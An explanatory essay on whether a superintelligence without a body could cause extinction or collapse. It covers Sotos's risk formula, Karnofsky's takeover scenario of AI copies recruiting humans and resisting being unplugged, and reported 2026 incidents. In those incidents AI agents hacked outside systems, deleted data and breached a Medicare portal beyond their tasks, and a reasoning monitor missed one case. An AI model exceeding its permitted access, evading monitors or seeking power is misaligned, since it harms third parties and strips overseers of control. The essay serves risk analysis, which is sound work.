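# How a superintelligence without a body could contribute to pandemics, nuclear war and planetary catastrophe

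## What are a superintelligence without a body and an existential catastrophe?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains, including science, strategic planning and social skills. This is the usual definition, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2014. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good had described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design machines better than itself. Good thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it told them how to keep it under control.

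Many people who worry about superintelligence fear that it could cause human extinction or another disaster from which humanity could not recover. The hazards they mention most often, such as pandemics and nuclear war, are physical, but a superintelligence might have no body. A disembodied AI runs as software and has no robot or other machine of its own, so it cannot carry a test tube or drive a truck. It could do harm only through people, networks, laboratories or weapons, and how dangerous it would be depends on those things as well as on the software.

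Many programs beat people at something without being superintelligent. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) calls a computing system a "savant" if it greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains. Pocket calculators and programs that predict how proteins fold are both savants. The paper illustrates the difference with an invented chart of 20 domains, in which the savant beats a human in two and the superintelligence in 17, so even a superintelligence could be worse than people at a few things.

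### Where current systems stand

As of December 2026 no known system meets Bostrom's definition, but the best ones are capable agents that plan steps toward a goal, use software tools, check the results and carry on. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that this length doubled every four months in METR's original chart, and that an updated chart shows some abilities still growing exponentially. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

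Models do less well where answers are hard to check. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The futurist Ramez Naam also sees a large gap between benchmarks and ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from benchmarks with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A system can do brilliant work in mathematics and still fall well short of Bostrom's definition, which requires superiority in almost every field.

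Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies, who said that both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. In internal tests, the sources said, these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. But Mills reported that no internal model has yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field.

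Outsiders can't easily judge how quickly that might change. METR has estimated that AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Central and peripheral systems

Sotos distinguishes a central system, which makes decisions, from the peripheral systems it uses to change the world. The central system can be a person, a program, or both together, and a peripheral system can be something like a weapon, a laboratory or a computer network. An intelligence that can neither communicate with the outside world nor manipulate it cannot affect anyone's life, however clever or malicious it is. Sotos uses the medical term "de-efferented" for this condition. Efferent nerves carry signals outward from the brain, and a patient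 who loses the use of them may be fully awake but almost unable to move or speak.

It takes little to leave that condition. Sotos counts words as a peripheral system, and gives the example of Thomas Paine, whose 1776 pamphlet *Common Sense* helped to set off the American Revolution. By that standard, a chatbot with no tools has a connection to the world as soon as one person acts on its answer. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree that a text-only interface can give a system indirect influence when people rely on its recommendations. They treat a robotic body as one channel of influence alongside software, communication networks, organisations and human operators.

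So the harmless case is narrow, and hardly anybody would pay to build a superintelligence and then never read what it wrote. Withholding a model from the public does not isolate it, because it can still reach the developer's own staff and networks. Anthropic similarly told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Sotos also uses the distinction to show that intelligence and destruction are only loosely related. A large asteroid can devastate the planet without any intelligence. Joseph Stalin was not a superintelligence, but he was able to have a million people killed in 1937 and 1938 through the Soviet security apparatus. Sotos remarks that the same brain could not have done this in Switzerland. From such cases, Sotos concludes that existential danger lies in the peripheral systems, and then gives a formula for the risk that a superintelligence would add.

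The examples support part of that conclusion by showing that catastrophe does not require great intelligence and that intelligence without means is harmless. They don't show how much more a far better planner could do with the same means, or how many new means it could acquire.

### Hazards, vulnerabilities and pathways

A few more terms describe how a decision leads to damage. An example with a navigation app can illustrate them. Suppose heavy rain floods a ford on a country road. The app, using an old map, recommends that road to a driver. The driver trusts the app, no barrier blocks the way, and the current sweeps the car away.

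The flooded ford is the hazard, a source of possible harm. The missing barrier and the driver's misplaced trust are vulnerabilities, weaknesses that let the hazard do harm. The pathway is the whole chain of causes, from the old map to the app's recommendation, then to the driver's decision, and finally to the water. The harm is indirect because the app's advice led to it only through the driver's actions.

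Either a gate across the road or a new map would be enough to break this pathway. The same holds when the hazard is a pathogen or a nuclear arsenal and the vulnerability is a weakness in how a society guards against it. A threat characterisation describes who or what could cause the harm, by which pathway and with what capabilities, and the obstacles to it.

### Misuse and loss of control

Nobody in that story wanted the car in the river, but the same harm could result from misuse or loss of control. Misuse is harm that people cause deliberately with an AI's help, for example if somebody feeds the app false traffic reports to send a rival into the water. Loss of control means that an AI acts against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct it. This would happen if the software kept directing cars to the ford after its operators ordered it to stop, and they found no way to correct it.

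In a case of misuse, the AI may do exactly what its user asks. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the user as supplying the harmful aim and the AI as changing what that user can accomplish. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better someone does at a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise use. Measuring uplift requires a comparison, for instance between similar people who work with and without the AI. The choice of task also matters, because better answers to written questions do not show that anyone would succeed in a laboratory.

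Loss of control can start with misalignment, in which a system's behaviour departs from the objectives or constraints that its designers intended. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that this requires neither consciousness nor hostility. A system might try to stay switched on, or to get more money and computing power, because these help with many goals. They add that this depends on the goal and the setting, and that no theorem shows that every capable AI will seek power. A misaligned system may also do little damage if it has few permissions and attentive supervisors, and control is lost only when those restraints fail.

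Misuse and loss of control require different defences. Perfect obedience would stop an AI from disregarding its operators, but it would not stop a user from using the AI to kill people. Preventing misuse requires developers to restrict who gets help and with what, while preventing loss of control requires them to limit what the system itself can do and be able to interrupt it. Real cases can involve both problems, or neither, as when a company releases an unsafe system because it expects a competitor to do so first.

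Both can nevertheless involve the same hazard. Bostrom describes a superintelligence that sets out to destroy humanity by plague and recruits or deceives human accomplices. Sotos calls the scenario valid, but thinks the more immediate worry is that malicious people will attempt the same thing with savant software. In Bostrom's scenario the people are part of the peripheral system, because the AI decides and they carry out its plan, whereas in Sotos's they are part of the central system. Some defences, such as a good public health service, would help against either.

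### Three endpoints

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity cannot recover. Operators being unable to stop one system is not enough to meet this definition, since people might regain control a week later. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three endpoints, all of which must be permanent.

Extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is left alive. A disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived, even if too few people were left to sustain a population, unless those survivors then died out. The policy research organisation RAND has studied extinction as a separate outcome.

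Irreversible civilisational collapse leaves people alive but permanently unable to maintain or rebuild a viable civilisation. A collapse still counts as recoverable if recovery takes centuries or does not bring back today's states and technologies.

Permanent disempowerment would mean that people have no meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and no realistic way to regain it, even if they are numerous, healthy and rich. It could happen gradually, as institutions hand over one decision after another for sensible reasons. Delegation alone doesn't amount to disempowerment if people can still revoke it.

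Sotos also discusses existential threats, but defines collapse as a profound loss of technological capacity, for example to a level at which a society could not communicate between the stars. This loss need not be permanent, so a calculation of how soon civilisation might collapse in Sotos's sense does not apply to irreversible collapse.

Showing that an event would cause severe harm falls far short of showing that it would cause an existential catastrophe. The larger claim requires explaining how the effects would spread, why efforts to stop them would fail, and why the survivors could never recover. Sienicki and Sienicki require separate support for each step. People live far apart and in very different circumstances, and some could adapt to losses that would ruin others. The Black Death caused a population collapse across Europe, but humanity survived. This doesn't guarantee that humanity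 would survive another catastrophe, but it shows that mass death can occur without extinction, so each needs its own argument.

Sienicki and Sienicki put the relation into a formula. Let $C$ be a civilisation-scale catastrophe to which AI contributes, $E$ the arrival at one or more of the three endpoints, and $Q$ the probability of avoiding all three once $C$ has happened. Then

$$P(E) = P(C)\,(1 - Q) + P(E \text{ without } C).$$

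They offer no estimates, so the numbers here are invented for illustration. If $P(C)$ is 10% and $Q$ is 95%, the first term is 0.5%. Evidence that such catastrophes are twice as likely would double it to 1%, so evidence about severe harm matters. But that evidence would not determine $Q$, and if $Q$ were 99.9%, the first term would be fifty times smaller in both cases. Nobody can find $Q$ by experiment. Recovery from local disasters is a poor guide to recovery from a global one, and a society that has not recovered after fifty years may still recover after two hundred.

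The second term covers endpoints that humanity reaches without such a catastrophe along the way, including gradual disempowerment. Casualty figures are weak evidence for or against disempowerment, because people could lose their say over the future during decades without a terrible accident, and such an accident would not show that they were losing it.

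## How can software act on the physical world?

A superintelligence without a body would have to work through what Sotos calls peripheral systems. These could include people it persuades or pays, computer networks, institutions that hand decisions to software, and machines that take commands. Current AI systems provide some evidence about each of these, though much more about networks and robots than about hired accomplices.

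### Persuading and paying people

Software needs only a screen to persuade people. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, cites a Swiss experiment in which AI changed strongly held opinions about 15% of the time, far more often than human persuaders did. The experiment drew loud protests because the researchers used the AI covertly.

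However, opinions are easier to change than conduct. The experiment doesn't show that an AI could talk somebody into committing a crime or working for months on a secret project. A 15% success rate is also much more useful to a manipulator who can approach thousands of strangers and needs to persuade only one than to a manipulator who needs a particular official.

People already misuse AI to manipulate other people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers eight months in which the company disrupted attempts to misuse its Claude models, including for influence operations, scams and fraud.

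An AI with money might not need to do much persuading, since people often do ordinary jobs for strangers without asking what the work is for. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) suggests that AIs could earn money through research and financial trading, and could recruit human allies by deception, threats or sincere promises. This is extrapolation, and the closest of the 2026 incidents described below was modest. One model looked for money to pay for a phone number, failed to get any, and managed without.

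Accomplices are also a weak point in any plan because they can refuse, ask questions or go to the police, and paying them leaves records. Helpers who don't know the real aim are less likely to object or report it, but they can't correct mistakes they don't understand.

### Computer networks

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. All four happened during tests of hacking ability built by the same outside firm. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released products.

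In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of its exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped once it concluded that the accounts were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task.

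Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that the internet was simulated. Its researchers then re-ran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model generally continued unless the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning selective reading of the evidence in favour of continuing.

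None of this shows an AI pursuing its own agenda. The models kept to the exercises people had set them, and some tried to stop. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no concealment and no attempt to evade oversight. It reported harm only to data and computer systems, and the models were well short of superintelligence.

In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the model again took unauthorised actions online, so the configuration error doesn't explain everything.

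OpenAI researchers asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, to look into public spending on medicine. On 19 June 2026, after failing to get non-public data from another Australian body, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The Australian prime minister said there was no evidence of access to personal information (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026).

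Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave as they did in the tests unless someone tells them to attack something. The Medicare agent doesn't refute this, because it was another company's. But nobody had told that agent to attack anything, which makes the same claim less reassuring for AI models in general.

People were slow to notice. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, and the company emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the breach. A similar problem had occurred with Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use to share their work. OpenAI models accessed the platform while taking a test of hacking ability (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). According to people familiar with the investigation, cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, the intrusion lasted for days and OpenAI noticed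 only well after it was over.

Access to a network gives control only over what is connected to it. The Medicare portal, for example, held statistics and could not have been used to control physical equipment. A more capable system could presumably reach more, perhaps including infrastructure, but defenders can use AI too. Anthropic found that its newer monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour seen in its incidents.

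### Authority that institutions delegate

An AI doesn't have to break into a system if people give it access. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish recommending an action from executing it. Permission to execute speeds things up, but it also removes a chance for someone to review the decision first. They add that an AI's formal authority can differ from its actual reach. The Medicare agent is an example of this, since it was assigned research but could technically reach someone else's server.

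AI companies' searches for problems in their models' activity show how much work they have delegated. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and the company had Claude review those. OpenAI's search covered billions of runs, according to Information Age. No human staff could read so much, so the companies also delegate part of the supervision to AI. That supervision can fail too. When Anthropic tried out a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact, it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the surroundings as simulated.

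Karnofsky expects people to delegate much more to AI because it is profitable. Companies might involve AI in high-level decisions and let it operate vehicles, and armed forces might let it fly drones. A superintelligence could then gain a great deal of power without seizing it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people may formally keep the right to take decisions back but lose the knowledge and organisation they would need to manage without the AI.

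For now, institutions can usually revoke the powers they delegate, and they can require approval before any irreversible action. But approval helps only if reviewers have enough information and time, and can refuse in practice. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations change much more slowly than software.

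### Laboratories, factories and robots

AI can already do some of the planning in scientific research. Generous and colleagues describe Google's AI Co-Scientist, which summarises literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments, then refines them with human feedback. An automated laboratory could let such a system send its designs straight to machines and get measurements back, but people would still have to deliver materials, maintain the equipment and fix jams. In factories, too, software controls machines that people built for a particular product and would have to rebuild for a different one. A laboratory or factory that an AI could run for years without human help is still an extrapolation.

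General-purpose robots could fill some of these gaps, and they are improving quickly. Language models can now control robots that weren't designed for them. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. The fifth version was very good.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a more systematic test with a simulated humanoid, which had 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model got five practice episodes, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then scored on ten new scenes. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, including all those that involved playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus or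 fitting parts from a conveyor. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models put only five dishes in the rack, and none got any laundry into a washing machine.

Tests on real robots matter more than tests in simulation, because simulated robots never break down. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers a test in which models used real two-armed robots to attempt 16 tasks, 30 times each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, about twice as often as GPT-6 Astra had two months earlier. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts.

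The best language model fully finished about one in ten of the hardest tasks on another real-robot benchmark, at roughly 30 minutes and $115 per success, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Playground calculates that the best model would finish nine in ten within a year if progress continued at the pace seen since September, but only about a quarter at the slower pace of the past two years. The faster projection extrapolates from only three months of progress, so the gap between the two figures seems a fair indication of the uncertainty.

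*Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, suggests that AI agents may soon be able to use any physical robot and any other device on the internet. It also lists current obstacles, such as doubtful reliability and long delays between commands. An AI that could use somebody else's robot would have little need for a body of its own.

### Is a body necessary?

An AI with strong enough cognitive abilities could act on the physical world by getting others to do physical tasks for it. The best-known reply to the common reassurance that an AI without a body can't hurt anyone comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Karnofsky summarises it, Bostrom imagines a system with "cognitive superpowers", including the ability to hack, manipulate people, generate wealth and plan better than humans.

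Karnofsky thinks AIs could be dangerous even if they merely matched skilled people who work remotely from a computer. Training a system takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimates that whoever created the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to pay for more. Karnofsky compares them to a huge, growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Most people would worry about that population even though its members couldn't reach Earth.

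Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* sets aside advanced nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement and superhuman persuasion, because many readers find them implausible. It still finds plenty of risk in an AI that thinks fast, remembers everything and plans better than people, but argues that the risk depends on the AI's surroundings. An AI in a small data centre in the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, and even in 17th-century London it might achieve little. It becomes dangerous in a connected society, where strangers can rent computing power and people live much of their lives through screens.

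The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks that arguments about superhuman AI confuse intelligence with work. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he criticizes the belief that thinking alone can solve problems. He supposes that a smarter-than-human AI appears on the web one day in 2045, and predicts that "not much" would happen the next day. Kelly argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading and contemplating every existing paper, because the papers don't contain enough data. Somebody has to run the experiments, and living things take days, months or years to produce results. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new without a collider. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related distinction between a system's capability and its power, meaning its ability to change its environment.

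Generous and colleagues argue that science may not have to keep advancing at its past pace. At the rate that predictions of the most complex protein structures improved between 1994 and 2016, they would not have matched the accuracy of AlphaFold, an AI program, until the 2070s. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations, a gain that better hardware alone would not have delivered until 2045. An analyst who extrapolated from past progress in 2015 would have predicted these advances decades too late.

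But both of these successes were computational, and they relied on measurements that people had spent decades collecting. Generous and colleagues themselves connect the biggest savings to problems where answers are easy to check. In mathematics, an AI can easily try a thousand ideas and discard 999. A new drug or engine can't be tested so easily, so Kelly's argument still applies there.

Kelly's argument is better as an argument about speed than about safety, though. Kelly was writing against the idea of an overnight transformation and accepts that a superhuman AI would accelerate science. An AI that needed twenty years of experiments could still finish them, unless people noticed and stopped it. Some dangerous routes may require no new science, because the hazard already exists and only access to it is missing. Delay gives people more opportunities to notice, but that helps very little unless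 they are watching.

The two sides also disagree about resources. Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies would need computers that somebody owns and electricity that somebody supplies. They might also be short of other resources. If a hundred million virtual biologists shared one laboratory, they would spend most of their time waiting to use it. Karnofsky answers that the copies could make money and use it to obtain property and hardware. This is plausible for a population of highly skilled workers, but so far the main evidence is that skilled humans can do it.

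Human cooperation might be the biggest limit. Karnofsky grants that people could unplug the servers, but thinks a large population of AIs could probably find a way to protect itself, for example with the help of human allies. This reply relies heavily on the premise that AI systems coordinate with each other to overthrow humanity, which Karnofsky states openly but doesn't try to defend in that essay. If they didn't coordinate, many of the copies would be working for their owners, and some would be helping to catch the rest. Anthropic's incidents don't support the premise, but they are only weak evidence against it because each run involved a single copy working in isolation.

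An AI without a body can still do harm, and in the 2026 incidents software already did damage far from where anyone meant it to act. The claim that AIs could defeat all of humanity is much larger. Whether it is true depends on how many resources they could acquire and how many people and other AIs would cooperate with them, and nobody has observed anything close to what that would require.

### Effective power

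Sienicki and Sienicki offer a way to keep these factors apart. They write a system's effective power as

$$\mathcal{P}_{\text{effective}} = F(\mathbf{c}, a, r, d, k;\, \eta).$$

Here $\mathbf{c}$ stands for the relevant cognitive capabilities, $a$ for autonomy, $r$ for access to resources and $d$ for delegated authority. $k$ covers coordination with other systems and how tightly they are coupled, and $\eta$ covers everything around the system, including institutions and controls. The expression is a list of things to ask about. It can't produce a number because nobody knows the function $F$. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a system may be powerful without having every item on the list, and that more of one item doesn't always mean more risk.

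Suppose a botanical garden uses an AI model to decide how much to water its plants. In one greenhouse, a gardener types a question every Monday, reads the answer and decides what to do. In another, the staff have connected the same model to soil sensors and valves. It adjusts the water every hour, can spend $200 a month on supplies, and runs unattended from Friday evening until Monday morning.

Suppose the plant list wrongly labels the cacti in both greenhouses as ferns, so the model recommends a lot of water. The gardener in the first greenhouse sees that the plants are cacti and ignores the advice. In the second, the valves keep opening all weekend, and by Monday the roots are rotting.

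The model's capabilities, $\mathbf{c}$, were identical in both greenhouses. In the second, the staff had given it more autonomy, resources and authority, and no gardener was there at the weekend. Coupling would matter if 300 gardens used the same model with the same faulty list, because all of them could lose their cacti on the same weekend even if their systems never communicated.

Giving a model more power to act can also prevent harm. If the plant list were right and a heatwave began on a Saturday, the connected model would save the ferns in the second greenhouse, while those in the first would dry out before anybody asked for advice. The staff could also make the system safer without changing the model, for instance by fitting valves that shut after ten minutes.

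Anthropic reported a similar pattern with real robots in July 2026. Models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but they could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move the robot. Testing the model alone would not show that difference, so Sienicki and Sienicki want evaluations to include the tools and support that a system will have in use. Even those results can go out of date if operators later give the system more access, as the garden's staff would if they connected the first greenhouse too.

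## Does a superintelligence add much to dangers that people already control?

The laboratories, weapons and networks that a disembodied AI would need already exist, and people run them. Sotos concludes that a superintelligence would add little to the existing danger, and that worrying about one does harm if it diverts resources from nearer threats. The argument goes as follows:

1. An intelligence can do harm only through peripheral systems, so the danger lies in those systems.
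2. Some peripheral systems that could end civilisation already exist, including nuclear weapons.
3. People with specialised "savant" software will be able to misuse these systems before any superintelligence can.
4. A superintelligence will therefore be one more actor on a list of people who could already end civilisation.

The danger depends on the user as well as on the peripheral systems, because weapons, unlike asteroids, need somebody to use them. In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) points out that a dangerous technology causes an existential catastrophe only when a suitable agent uses it, through malice or by mistake. Defenders can therefore try to reduce the risk from the agent as well as from the weapon.

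The claim that people will be able to cause such harm before a superintelligence exists also needs more support. Sotos reasons that superhuman biology software must come before a superintelligence, because a superintelligence has to excel at biology too. But a general system could become superhuman at biology and at most other things at the same time. Even if the specialised software came first, it might be only a few months earlier, which would leave people little time to misuse it.

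Sotos accepts that a superintelligence might invent entirely new weapons, but thinks it would not need to if people had left the existing ones unsecured.

### A formula for how long civilisation lasts

To work out how much one more actor matters, Sotos uses a formula from earlier research into why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, starts from two quantities. $N$ is the number of actors who could end civilisation, and $P$ is the probability that any one of them does so in a given year. If they act independently, civilisation survives one year with probability $(1-P)^N$ and $y$ years with probability $(1-P)^{Ny}$. Setting the second expression equal to 0.5 and solving for $y$ gives the median lifetime in years:

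$$LD_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{N \ln(1-P)}$$

$LD_{50}$ stands for "lethal duration", by analogy with the median lethal dose in pharmacology, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. When $P$ is small, $LD_{50}$ is close to $0.69/(NP)$, so doubling either the number of actors or their willingness halves the median. The end of civilisation here means collapse in Sotos's sense, which need not be permanent.

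Suppose that 3,000 molecular biologists know how to end civilisation, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so every year. The median time until one of them does it is then 231 years. Adding a superintelligence that is exactly as likely to act as each biologist shortens the median by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is 23 years, and adding the superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours.

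The loss shrinks roughly with the square of $N$. The superintelligence looks trivial in a world with many dangerous people partly because Sotos measures the risk in lost years. It adds about one in a million to the annual risk in both examples, but a civilisation with a median lifespan of 23 years has fewer years to lose.

### A more hostile superintelligence

A hostile superintelligence would presumably be more dangerous than an average biologist, so Sotos allows for unequal actors. An actor who is $k$ times as likely to act counts as $k$ ordinary actors, provided that no actor's annual probability of acting is above about 0.1. A superintelligence 100 times as dangerous as a biologist would therefore be like 100 more biologists, which Sotos calls "hardly a newsworthy event".

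In a 2008 survey, scholars of existential risk gave 5% odds that a superintelligence would kill a billion people before 2100. Sotos then assumes 5% every year, an annual risk about 90 times as high. In the formula, this superintelligence counts as 50,000 biologists and cuts the median from 231 years to about 13.

The same superintelligence makes much less difference if more people could already end civilisation. The figures below use the formula with $P$ set to one in a million for each person and 0.05 for the superintelligence.

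| People able to end civilisation | Median lifetime without the superintelligence | Median lifetime with it | Chance of collapse within 20 years without it | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 13 years | 6% | 65% |
| 30,000 | 23 years | 8.7 years | 45% | 80% |
| 180,000 | 3.9 years | 3.0 years | 97% | 99% |

With 180,000 people, the superintelligence hardly matters, because civilisation is very likely to collapse anyway. Sotos calls this a ceiling effect: the probability of collapse can't exceed 100%, so a superintelligence can add at most the difference between 100% and the risk people already pose. With fewer than 50,000 people, the superintelligence is a bigger threat than all of them combined. But Sotos argues that a world with 50,000 such people is closer and more probable than software with the goal of killing everyone.

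Sotos acknowledges that, because of the ceiling effect, better savant software for biology could oddly reduce the threat from superintelligence. The software would make people so dangerous that a superintelligence could add little to the danger, but nobody would be safer. The risk that a superintelligence adds can therefore be tiny even if the superintelligence is extremely dangerous.

### How many people, and how willing?

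How much a superintelligence adds to the danger depends on how many people could already end civilisation. For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts the number at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. If only those two could do it, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year, the median time until civilisation ended would be about 347,000 years. Sotos's hostile superintelligence would cut that to 14 years.

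The figure of 180,000 for biotechnology is the approximate number of people who published at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. Sotos used it as a proxy for the number of people who could exploit some future technique, and called it a maximum because some authors publish under more than one name. The number engineering organisms was "certainly far smaller". Someone who has published five articles is competent in genetics, but ending civilisation would take much more than that.

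If 180,000 people had had this ability since the start of 2016, each with a one-in-a-million annual chance of using it, civilisation would have had only about a 14% chance of lasting until the end of 2026. It may have survived by luck, but more likely far fewer people have the ability, or they are much less inclined to use it. Sotos expects the number to grow quickly as software makes biology easier, and experiments on biological uplift offer some evidence of how fast that could happen.

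The number of people who could cause human extinction, $N$, is probably lower still. RAND scientist Michael Vermeer reports in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that killing everyone would be very hard even for an AI. If no person can do it today, $N$ is zero, and the first AI that could do it would account for all of the risk.

Willingness is just as uncertain. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) finds that several violent groups have shown an interest in destroying humanity, but that their ambition has vastly exceeded their capability. The best-known example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. According to *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025), it had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with real expertise in science, and some of its leaders were trying to bring about an apocalypse. Its attack on the Tokyo subway killed thirteen people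 and injured thousands (Irregular Warfare Initiative, *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*), but came nowhere near ending civilisation.

So the people who wanted to do enormous harm have lacked the ability, which has mostly belonged to people with no wish to do such harm. An AI that helped a group like Aum would add actors far more willing to do it than the average biologist. Another of Sotos's examples shows how much willingness matters. If 2,755 billionaires and billionaire families could each end civilisation, and each had the usual one-in-a-million annual chance of doing so, the median time until one did would be 251 years. If just one of them had a 15% annual chance, it would be 4.2 years. A single determined actor, human or machine, can therefore add more risk than thousands of reluctant ones.

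Because we don't know how many people could end civilisation, a superintelligence also adds more danger than a calculation using the average number would suggest. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 180,000 people could end civilisation and a 50% chance that nobody could. The hostile superintelligence then raises the chance of collapse within 20 years from about 49% to 81%. Almost all of the increase comes from the case in which nobody could end civilisation. The ceiling effect is therefore a reason to dismiss superintelligence only if we are confident that civilisation is in great danger without it.

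### Independence, constant risk and copies

The formula assumes that the actors don't influence each other, so counting a superintelligence as one more actor leaves out its effect on the others. It might influence a great many of them. It could help people who lack the skills to do harm, or persuade people who otherwise wouldn't want to. It could also help police and doctors stop such people.

Nielsen thinks the main problem is the power a superintelligence would give people. He expects it to greatly reduce the expertise and resources needed to make dangerous technologies, whether or not it ever escapes control. This is close to Sotos's view that people with software are the threat, but Nielsen sees it as a reason to worry about superintelligence, which could make many more people a threat. Sotos would answer that savant software will already have done this before a superintelligence exists.

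Nielsen also notes that anyone who can build one such mind can scale it up to a million copies. If a million copies each had a biologist's one-in-a-million chance and acted independently, adding them to the 3,000 biologists would cut the median from 231 years to about eight months. If the copies always made the same decision, they would count as a single actor, and the median would barely change. Real copies would probably fall in between. AIs from different companies might not be independent either. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), the AI researcher Abram Demski notes that companies train their systems with similar methods and data.

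The assumption of constant risk is also doubtful, as Sotos acknowledges. If the number of capable people grew by 2% a year, the median would fall from 231 years to about 86. Better defences would lengthen it by reducing the number who could succeed. The formula also leaves out what people might learn from a narrow escape. The risk from a superintelligence could change abruptly, too. The system might do nothing harmful for ten years while people could still switch it off, and become dangerous only when they no longer could. A fixed 5% a year would then be too high at first and perhaps far too low later.

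The formula is still useful because it shows that a threat can be serious in itself yet add little to the danger from others, and that securing a technology matters more as more people become able to misuse it. But it can't show that superintelligence is unimportant, because that depends on the values of $N$ and $P$, which nobody knows.

### The vulnerability window

Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above beetles, and could foresee and evade any defence. Sotos considers this belief dangerous because it could persuade people to give up on defences that would work against human attackers. The belief may also be false, because a superintelligence need not be all-seeing and greater intelligence doesn't guarantee safety from less intelligent creatures. Snakes have tiny brains, but they bite about five million people a year, and 100,000 of them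 die.

Sotos also describes a "vulnerability window", the period before a superintelligence has the tools to carry out its plan, when people can still stop it. A machine might become superintelligent within minutes and immediately devise a perfect plan, but if the plan requires radio transmitters every thousand feet around the world, somebody still has to build them. The fewer ready-made tools the machine starts with, the longer people have to stop the plan.

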